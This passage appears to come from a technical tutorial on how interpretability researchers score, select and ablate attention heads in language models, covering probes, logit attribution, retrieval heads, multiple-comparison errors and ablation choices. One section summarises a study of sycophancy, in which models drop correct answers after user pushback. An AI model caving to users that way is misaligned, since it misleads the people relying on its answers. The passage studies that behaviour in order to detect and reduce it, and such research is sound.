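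Tran and colleagues then used the attention of the top eight heads to sort search results. Averaged over 15 datasets, contrastive selection beat raw selection in all four models, by 0.8 to 3.8 points on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. The largest gaps were on a dataset of near-duplicate questions from Quora, where Qwen3-4B scored 81.2 with the contrastive heads, 61.0 with the raw ones and 71.3 with all its heads. All three scores were below the 86.7 of the original search order. The experiment tests whether a head's attention is useful for sorting documents, but not whether the model itself relies on that head.

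### Difference in the head's output

An output score compares the vectors that the head produces:

‖ mean over pairs of [ z(l, h) on x⁺ − z(l, h) on x⁻ ] ‖

where the double bars denote length. Multiplying the difference by O(h) first gives the change that reaches the residual stream. Unlike the attention score, this one registers a head that reads the same noun in both prompts and copies a different number.

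A common alternative is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that predicts the condition from the head's output, z. The probe computes σ(w · z + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit w and b on some prompts and measure accuracy on others. Output that is the same in both conditions can't help the probe, so probe accuracy is also a differential score, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. On the four invented pairs, a probe would separate the conditions perfectly for both head B and head D.

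Both versions are correlational. They show that a head's output contains the information, but not whether any later part of the model uses it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, for example, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user says something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B did this after 40.7% of its correct first answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Llama-3.2-3B did it after 51.7%.

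Genadi and colleagues trained probes to tell conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. They trained one probe for each head and others for the residual stream and the MLP outputs. In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLP outputs. Of the head probes, only a small group, mostly in the middle layers, had high accuracy.

The researchers then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and steered the top ones by adding a multiple of the probe's direction w to their outputs. They did the same for the residual stream and the MLPs, and also tried random directions.

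| Where and how they steered | Gemma-3-4B gives way | Llama-3.2-3B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLPs, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The MLP probes were highly accurate, yet steering along their directions did no better than steering along random ones. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe decodes. Steering the heads worked better, especially in Llama. But the baselines vary only the direction or the type of component, and none steers randomly chosen heads in the same way, so the experiment doesn't test whether ranking heads by probe accuracy selected the right ones.

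The probes may also have separated the conditions by wording alone. In the study's printed example, the two conversations are identical until the model's second answer, which opens with an apology in one and a polite objection in the other. A probe could detect that difference if the activations came from those words. The score also depends on the type of probe. When Genadi and colleagues used a small neural network instead of the linear classifier, more heads had high accuracy.

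They also compared attention patterns in Gemma between the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy and the 32 with the lowest. While the model wrote its second answer, the high-scoring heads concentrated on the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the low-scoring heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. This fits the idea that the high-scoring heads pass on the user's doubt, but this evidence is also correlational.

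### Projection onto the answer

The model computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream, after a rescaling, with a fixed vector for that token. Call this vector u(w). The final stream is a sum that includes the output of every head, so each head has its own share of the logit. This method is called direct logit attribution. For agreement, the relevant direction is u = u(are) − u(is), and the projection score is

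mean over pairs of [ u · O(h) · z(l, h) on x⁺ − u · O(h) · z(l, h) on x⁻ ]

Subtracting the two projections requires using the same direction, u, for both prompts. On the singular prompt, the correct-minus-wrong direction is u(is) − u(are), which is −u. A researcher who projects the head's output on each prompt onto that prompt's own correct-minus-wrong direction must therefore add the two results. With either method, a head that promotes "are" equally on both prompts scores zero.

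The sign of the projection also matters. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a case where the correct answer was the letter A and one head consistently promoted Q, so its projection was negative. Splitting the projection by condition can reveal more. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this for a model that places digits in a grid, and finds a head that lowers a digit's logit throughout a column if the column already contains that digit and raises it otherwise.

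The projection score is more specific than the previous two because it measures how strongly a head promotes a particular answer. It is still measured while the model runs normally, so it does not show what would happen without the head. It also counts only the head's direct effect on the logits, so a head that passes the subject's number to a later head, which then promotes "are", can score zero.

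Later components can also erase what a head wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) found this in a four-layer model, where six heads in the third layer removed about 91% of the output of one head in the first. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and the first-layer head's projection onto "bottom" against "top" suggested that it was helping. Feeding this head 300 unrelated texts in place of the prompt hardly changed that projection, so the direction of the head's output is largely independent of its input.

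A paired difference would have avoided this mistake, because a push that is the same in both conditions cancels out. It would not help if the erased output varied with the condition, because the head's projection would then differ greatly between conditions while the head still had little effect on the answer. The study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can happen but not how common it is.

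### Ablating one head at a time

The remaining kind of score comes from removing each head and measuring the change in behaviour. Let g(x) be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", on plural and singular prompts alike, and g(x, h) the same number with head h ablated. The score is a difference of differences:

mean over pairs of { [ g(x⁺) − g(x⁺, h) ] − [ g(x⁻) − g(x⁻, h) ] }

Suppose g is 3 on the plural prompt and −3 on the singular one. Ablating a head that tracks the subject's number might change these to 2 and −2, for a score of 1 − (−1) = 2. Ablating a head that always promotes "are" might change them to 2 and −4, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. If the researcher instead used the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, ablating the tracking head would lower this difference by 1 on both prompts, and the subtraction would wrongly give the head a score of zero.

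This score is causal because it measures how removing the head changes the output through every path, including later heads and MLPs. Its main weakness is that it can miss a head whose function other heads duplicate. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that seemed to help models choose between the meanings of ambiguous words. In a 14-million-parameter model, this reduced performance more than ablating baseline heads did. In a 410-million-parameter model, the effects were very small and had disappeared by the best-performing layer, possibly because other heads did the same work.

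Another drawback of the ablation score is the amount of computation it requires. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that the method needs a separate evaluation for every head in every layer. For a model with 1,024 heads and a panel of 400 pairs, that is about 820,000 runs. The other scores need only one run per prompt, because a single run yields the attention weights and outputs of all the heads. Gradient scores, covered in a later section, approximate the ablation score with much less computation.

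The result also depends on implementing the ablation correctly. A common implementation mistakenly alters the layer's output after the heads have been mixed together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that, in GPT-2 small, scores from this implementation had almost no correlation with those from a correct one.

### Retrieval heads and LOCOS

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) inserted a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked the model a question it could answer by copying the needle. They counted a head as copying a token if the model was generating that token and the head's largest attention weight was on the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, averaged over about 600 tests.

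This attention score has no paired condition, but the matching rule excludes heads that always attend to the first token. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold Wu and colleagues set for a retrieval head. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

The matching rule also limits which heads the score can detect. Suppose the needle places a character called Yuki beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. Earlier layers may have added information about Yuki to the residual stream at "Tower". A head could then attend to "Tower" and promote "Yuki", but it would get no credit because the two tokens differ.

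Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, developed a score for such cases, which they call LOCOS. It asks how far a head pushes towards the correct token y by reading position j:

φ(j) = a(i, j) · u(y) · O(h) · V · r(l, j)

This is the direct projection from above, split up by the position the head reads from. LOCOS adds up φ over the needle and subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length contributes. With n tokens in the needle and N in the whole text, the score is

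Σ φ(j) inside the needle − [ n / (N − n) ] · Σ φ(j) outside the needle

The researchers average this over every step at which the model generates a correct answer token. In their example, a 12-token needle sits in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the rest of the text contributes 58.3. Rescaling the 58.3 to 12 tokens gives 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. Without the rescaled subtraction, the small contributions from thousands of irrelevant tokens would have outweighed the needle's.

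Gema and colleagues tested the score on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require the model to understand the needle rather than copy matching words. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, the top head's average score was 0.97 on literal prompts but 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads from each ranking by replacing their query vectors with an average, which makes a head's attention nearly independent of the text. They measured performance on 800 held-out prompts with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, scored 0.401 before ablation.

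| How they ranked the heads | ROUGE-L after ablating 5 heads | After ablating 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching on literal prompts | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402 throughout. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought it close to zero in five of the six models tested and to about 0.1 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

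Unlike token matching, LOCOS subtracts the score for the rest of the text and measures what the head writes, using a projection. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues ranked the heads by the same subtraction but with attention weights in place of φ. Ablating the top 50 heads from this ranking lowered ROUGE-L in Qwen3-8B to 0.148. In that model, the subtraction therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement over token matching on NoLiMa, and the projection accounts for the rest. The projection also helped in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, but made little difference in two other models. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking did better when 20 heads were ablated, lowering ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

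The ablation test might seem circular, because LOCOS selects heads that push towards the answer, and removing them should lower the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing towards the answer from text outside the needle, and performance stays near its original level. But a head also gets a negative score if it pushes against the answer when it reads the needle, and removing such a head would do no harm whether the LOCOS heads retrieve the answer or only push towards it. Better evidence is that ablating the LOCOS heads left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts near their original accuracy, so the heads are not needed for answering in general.

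LOCOS's advantage over token matching depends on the task. On two other long-text benchmarks, removing 50 LOCOS heads from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. Removing LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of the twelve comparisons across six models and both benchmarks. On the benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, removing the token-matching heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

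LOCOS may favour late layers because it relies on direct projection, and the outputs of late layers pass through fewer later components. In Qwen3-8B, the highest LOCOS scores were in layers 29 to 34 of 36. A score from activation patching also favoured late layers in that model, but only two of its top ten heads were also in the LOCOS top ten.

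## Ranking heads and choosing a set

After scoring every head in the model, the experimenter must decide how many to keep. The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number, such as the top five, or a fixed share, such as the top 2%, which is three heads in GPT-2 small and about twenty in a model with 1,024. This makes results easy to compare across tasks, but it selects heads even if none of them matters. A threshold, such as the retrieval score of 0.1 that Wu and colleagues used, lets the set vary in size or be empty, but the right value depends on the scale of the score.

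Some scores rank heads in certain layers higher for reasons unrelated to function. Direct projection, for example, tends to favour late layers. A quota that takes the same number of heads from every layer corrects for this, but it also brings in weak heads from layers that contribute nothing.

A cumulative curve, which shows the model's performance after ablating the top head, then the top two, and so on, helps the experimenter choose k. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ablating two heads lowered accuracy by 35 points, and ablating five lowered it by about 41. The curve then levelled off, so they used five heads throughout. A curve can also level off because performance has hit its floor, in which case the remaining heads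 may still matter.

### Luck at the top of the list

Suppose an experimenter tests each of 1,024 heads for a difference between the two conditions at the usual 5% significance level. If no head responds to the property, about 51 will pass anyway (1,024 × 0.05). If 20 heads do respond and all pass, about 50 of the other 1,004 will pass too, so roughly 70% of the significant heads will be false positives.

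The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value below about 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5% but misses many weak heads. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i where p(i) ≤ 0.05 · i/1,024, and keeps all the heads up to that point. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the heads it keeps are false positives. Passing a corrected test doesn't make a head important. With enough pairs, nearly every head will pass, because "key" and "keys" are different tokens and few heads produce exactly the same output for both.

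Taking the top k heads without a test leads to a similar problem. Suppose each head's mean difference has a standard error of 0.05 logits and no head has a real effect. The highest of 1,024 independent scores would be about 0.16 logits, and the top 20 would average about 0.12. On new prompts, the same 20 heads would average about zero. When some effects are real, the top scores are still too high on average, because heads whose scores are raised by error are more likely to reach the top.

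Selecting heads by a measure and then reporting that measure on the same prompts is circular analysis, an error that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described in neuroscience in 2009. The circularity is most obvious when the score is an ablation effect. With a correlational score, ablation provides a new measurement, but a head that ranks high because of a quirk of the prompts may also have a larger ablation effect on those prompts.

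The remedy is to rank the heads on one set of prompts and measure the effect of ablating them on another. If the experimenter also uses ablation results to choose k, they should use a third set of prompts for that choice. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, held out whole tasks rather than just prompts. They used 26 tasks to score one type of head and measured the ablations on 19 others, although four of those were variations of existing tasks. When Bair and colleagues ablated the five heads they had found with GSM8K, accuracy on a separate arithmetic dataset fell by 60 points. Ablating the heads they had found with the arithmetic dataset lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37 points.

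### Stable rankings that are wrong

Split-half correlation measures how much of a ranking is noise. The experimenter divides the pairs at random into two halves, ranks the heads on each, and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / [N(N² − 1)]

where D is the difference between a head's two ranks and N is the number of heads. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

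The rank correlation between the two halves can be misleading because most heads have little effect. If the same 20 heads rank highest in both halves but the other 1,004 are in random order, ρ is only about 0.06. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on correlations across all heads. The overlap between the two top-k sets is more informative, as long as the experimenter compares it with chance. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 share 0.4 heads on average.

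The ordinary correlation r between the two halves' scores also gives a rough estimate of how inflated the top scores are. The reliability of the full panel is about 2r/(1 + r), so r = 0.5 gives 0.67. If the real effects and the errors are both roughly normal around zero, a head that scores 0.30 should score about 0.20 on new pairs of the same kind.

However, both halves share any flaw in the panel. If both nouns always change together, a head that copies the nearest noun will rank high in each half, and adding more pairs will only make its high rank more stable.

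Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the ranking procedure can also create agreement by itself. They trained transformers with eight layers of 128 heads to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. They extracted circuits from each model and ranked the heads by their number of connections in the circuit. A circuit is a small set of components that preserves the model's predictions when the rest are ablated.

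Sheng and Fu measured the overlap between the two models' top-ten sets with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.67 on examples that both models got right, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads tied on number of connections, and the procedure broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which favours the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. In a separate analysis with no ties at the cutoff, it was 0.0059, compared with 0.0053 expected by chance.

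Heads within a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their blocks of the output projection, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Separately trained models could therefore perform the same computation with differently numbered heads, so the low overlap doesn't show that the two models solve the task differently. It does show that most of the original overlap depended on the tie-breaking rule, so a study that ranks heads by counts should report how it handles ties.

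### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, since many of its methods produce plausible findings on untrained networks with random weights.

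In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better. Probes work on the random copies in large part because a random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

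The paper proposes a test based on this comparison. Let T be the result of the analysis on the trained network, such as probe accuracy, and B the number of random networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a result of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

To apply this to a head ranking, the experimenter would run the whole procedure on each random network, including the selection of the top k. T could be the selected heads' average probe accuracy on held-out prompts. The comparison accounts for selection because the procedure also picks the heads that score highest by chance in each random network. This test is hard to pass with correlational scores, since even a random head produces different outputs for "key" and "keys". It is much easier to pass with ablation effects measured in logits, because a random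 network has no real preference for "are" that an ablation could remove.

The paper calls the random-weight comparison a low bar. It also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks, with networks that keep their trained word vectors but have random layers, and with shuffled labels. For minimal pairs, shuffling the labels means swapping x⁺ and x⁻ in a random half of the pairs. An experimenter can repeat this many times, recording the highest score among all heads each time. A head whose original score is higher than 95% of these recorded scores passes a test that corrects for the number of heads.

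### Heads that rank high on two scores

A head can rank high on one score but matter for a reason that score doesn't measure. Yin and Steinhardt studied this problem in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked whether induction heads or function-vector heads let a model learn a task from examples in the prompt. To score function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

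The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But in most models, the top heads on one score were around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so ablating a larger share of the induction ranking will also remove many function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads from each ranking. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, and as the sets grew, the drop approached the one caused by ablating function-vector heads. They then repeated the experiment without the top 2% of function-vector heads in the induction set or the top 2% of induction heads in the function-vector set. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about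 as much as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

Excluding only the top 2% of heads on the other measure leaves some heads in each set that still score fairly high on it. This makes the result for induction heads more convincing, since ablating them did little damage even though the set probably included some weaker function-vector heads. The result for function-vector heads is less clear, because some of their effect could come from heads that also do some induction.

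The answer also depends on the behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure of how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They found that ablating induction heads did more damage on this measure than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports the same contrast in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. Ablating function-vector heads did more damage to learning from examples, while ablating induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in prediction from about the 50th token to the 500th.

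### Redundant heads and joint effects

Even a perfectly measured ranking may not give the best set, because the effect of ablating one head can depend on which others are active. Suppose the average logit difference is 4 and heads A and B produce it in one of three ways.

| How A and B work | Both active | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently: each adds 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
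| Redundantly: either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Jointly: both are necessary | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If heads A and B are redundant, ablating either one alone has no effect, so both score zero. If two other heads, C and D, independently contribute 0.5 and 0.3 to the logit difference, a ranking by single ablations puts them first. Ablating C and D together lowers the logit difference by 0.8, but ablating A and B together would lower it by 4, even though they rank last.

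Restoring heads has the opposite weakness. If the experimenter starts with both heads disabled and turns one back on, each redundant head scores 4, but heads that only work together score zero. The function-vector score restores heads one at a time in this way, so it could miss such heads. A correlational score can find both members of a redundant pair, since both carry the subject's number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a similar example to argue that the data may support more than one explanation. In its system, nodes A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keeping either node alone preserves the behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by setting each node to 1 in turn while the input is 0. Either change makes the output 1, so both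 nodes contribute. In a real model, later heads may also compensate for an ablated one, as the next section explains.

Testing every pair in a model with 1,024 heads would take 523,776 ablations, and testing every larger set is impractical. Greedy search is a compromise that chooses one head at a time. It starts with the head whose ablation does the most damage, scores the others again with that head disabled, adds the one whose ablation now does the most damage, and repeats until it has k heads. It can still miss a redundant pair, because neither head looks useful until the search has picked the other.

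### Scoring heads in groups

Bair and colleagues used compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a few large values from a small number of combined measurements. They ablated random groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero and recorded the model's accuracy for each group. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + Σ xⱼ · (1 if head j is ablated, 0 if not) + error

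Here xⱼ is the estimated effect of ablating head j. The researchers balanced the groups so that each head was ablated in about the same number of measurements. With more heads than measurements, many sets of effects would fit equally well, so they used Lasso regression, which adds a penalty proportional to Σ|xⱼ| and sets most of the effects to zero. They then selected the five heads with the most negative effects.

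The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost when Bair and colleagues ablated five heads chosen by each method.

| Method | Evaluations | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single ranking | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
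| Compressed sensing | 100 to 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

Greedy search did more damage than ranking heads individually on all four tasks, which is direct evidence that the five best individual heads are not always the best set of five. Compressed sensing came close to or beat the individual ranking on three tasks, with at most a fifth of the evaluations. Across six models, ablating the five heads it selected lowered GSM8K accuracy by 23 to 61 points and average accuracy on four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points.

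The method sometimes found heads that many tasks need, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. They removed these before the main tests, which accounts for part of that specificity. Ablating one such head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The choice of individual heads is also less certain than the size of the damage suggests. Compressed sensing recovered on average only a third of the top five heads from the single ranking with 100 evaluations, and about half with 300.

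Ablating groups of heads can reveal redundancy, but only partly. If ablating A causes a 4-logit drop only when B is also ablated, and each head is ablated in a tenth of the measurements, A's average effect is 0.4 logits, which is above zero but still below head C's 0.5. The linear model treats the rest of the interaction as noise.

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build redundancy into the definition of the set. They look for the smallest set of heads from which any K members can restore a chosen share of the performance lost when the whole set is turned off. To make the search feasible in Gemma-9B, they first ablate blocks of five layers to find the important blocks, then test random groups of heads within them. They measure performance with a classifier that reads the model's final-layer vectors, so the method finds heads that make the information available, whether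 or not the model uses it to answer.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require choosing groups of heads in advance. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. A head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, so the method continues the fit in two versions, one with slight pressure to open the gates and one with slight pressure to close them.

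| Type of head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

When two heads are redundant, the pressure to close gates should shut one head's gate and leave the other's open, and which one stays open may vary from run to run. Nam and colleagues found much variation of this kind when they fitted gates with ten random seeds on each of four Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On grammar tasks, 68% to 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 0.7% to 1.5% were in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% were facilitating in every run. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for a task. Some of the variation may also come from noise in the fitting, since ten runs give a head ten chances to cross the threshold.

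The scores were checked by switching heads off in order of rank, starting from the gate values obtained when the fitting favoured open gates. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads hardly changed its probability.

A contrastive version of the method comes closer to using minimal pairs. Nam and colleagues gave a model the same tasks either as ten worked examples or as a written instruction with one example. Using five tasks, they fitted a single set of gates to preserve performance in one format and destroy it in the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task. Gates fitted to preserve learning from examples reduced accuracy at turning singular nouns into plurals only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates fitted to preserve instruction-following reduced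 accuracy to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. The two formats therefore seem to depend on partly different heads, although how well the gates separate them varies with the task.

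## Intervening on the chosen heads

A head can top a correlational ranking without affecting the model's answer. For instance, it may write the subject's number in a direction that no later component reads and that has no effect on the logits. To test whether the behaviour depends on a head, the experimenter has to change what the head does.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention to the same degree, but only one had a large effect when ablated.

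### What to put in place of the head's output

Most interventions replace z(l, h), the vector a head produces before the output projection. They differ in what they replace it with, and therefore in what they test.

| Intervention | New output of the head | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The average of z(l, h) over a set of reference prompts | What happens if the head writes its average output on every prompt? |
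| Resample ablation | z(l, h) from a randomly chosen reference prompt | What happens if the head responds to a different prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that changes the model's predictions least | How well can the model do when the head's output carries no information about the prompt? |
| Attention masking | The weighted average with no weight on chosen tokens | Does the behaviour depend on what the head reads from those tokens? |
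| Steering | z(l, h) + αw, where w is a direction and α a strength | Can a push in this direction change the behaviour? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over the reference prompts and the part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The average can matter even though it carries no information about the prompt, because the later layers were trained with it present.

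The reference prompts determine what mean and resample ablation remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both delete information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. In an agreement task, averaging over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts removes the subject's number but keeps the information that a verb should come next. Averaging over plural prompts alone would keep the plural signal, so the ablation would harm mainly the singular prompts.

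Suppose a head adds 4 logits in favour of "are" on a plural prompt and 2 on the matching singular prompt. The next table shows how each replacement changes the logit difference between the correct and the wrong verb, assuming no other component's output changes.

| Replacement | Plural prompt | Singular prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | +2 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | −1 | −1 |
| Output from a random prompt of either kind | 0 or −2 | 0 or −2 |
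| Output from the other prompt in the pair | −2 | −2 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all lower the logit difference by an average of 1 across the two prompts. But zero ablation lowers it sharply on the plural prompt and raises it on the singular one. On a panel with only plural prompts, the head would look four times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a common scale. If a component's activity is a(x) on one prompt and a(x′) on its partner, the dose of a replacement value v is

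λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Keeping the original value is a dose of 1, using the midpoint between the two prompts' values is a dose of 0, and swapping in the partner's value is a dose of −1. In the example above, zero ablation is a dose of −3 on the plural prompt, which reverses the number signal at three times its natural strength, and a dose of +3 on the singular prompt, which triples the signal.

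### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can lower performance. Deletion removes information that the model would have used. Spoofing adds information that is wrong or conflicts with the other activations, as when resample ablation gives a plural prompt the output for a singular subject. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson use the constant

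a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the original model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the head's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Usually, a is initialized to the mean and adjusted by gradient descent.

In theory, no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so their loss can't be lower. Resample ablation uses many values, and its loss is an average over them, so it can't be lower than the loss for the best of those values.

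Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. If a prompt mentions Mary and John and ends as Mary hands over an apple, GPT-2 small continues with "John". For the median head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all the excess loss to spoofing. If so, the values that the common methods insert cause most of the damage measured on this task.

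The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking they got by taking replacement activations from matched prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation takes more compute because the best constants depend on which heads the experimenter ablates together. It also needs a balanced panel of prompts. If "are" is the correct answer to every prompt, the optimal constant can push the output towards "are" and hide the effect of removing the head.

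The simpler methods, zero and mean ablation, sometimes give similar results. When Bair and colleagues ablated their five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

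In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of a set of reasoning heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of a comparison set. The researchers then used zero ablation as a more aggressive test. This is a legitimate way to test what happens without the heads, but a positive result is less convincing when researchers choose the method after seeing another one fail to separate the groups.

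### Activations the model would not produce

Zero ablation often replaces a head's output with a value far from any it normally produces. Mean and resample ablation usually stay closer, but even an output from a real prompt can create an unnatural state, because the rest of the activations come from a different prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a geometric example. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

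Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use. An intervention that causes a pernicious divergence can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect because, in a real network, researchers don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason.

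Steering can change activations by especially large amounts, since the experimenter chooses its strength. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Successful steering shows that later components respond to the direction, but not that they depend on the head for it in normal use. The next section compares steering at selected and random heads.

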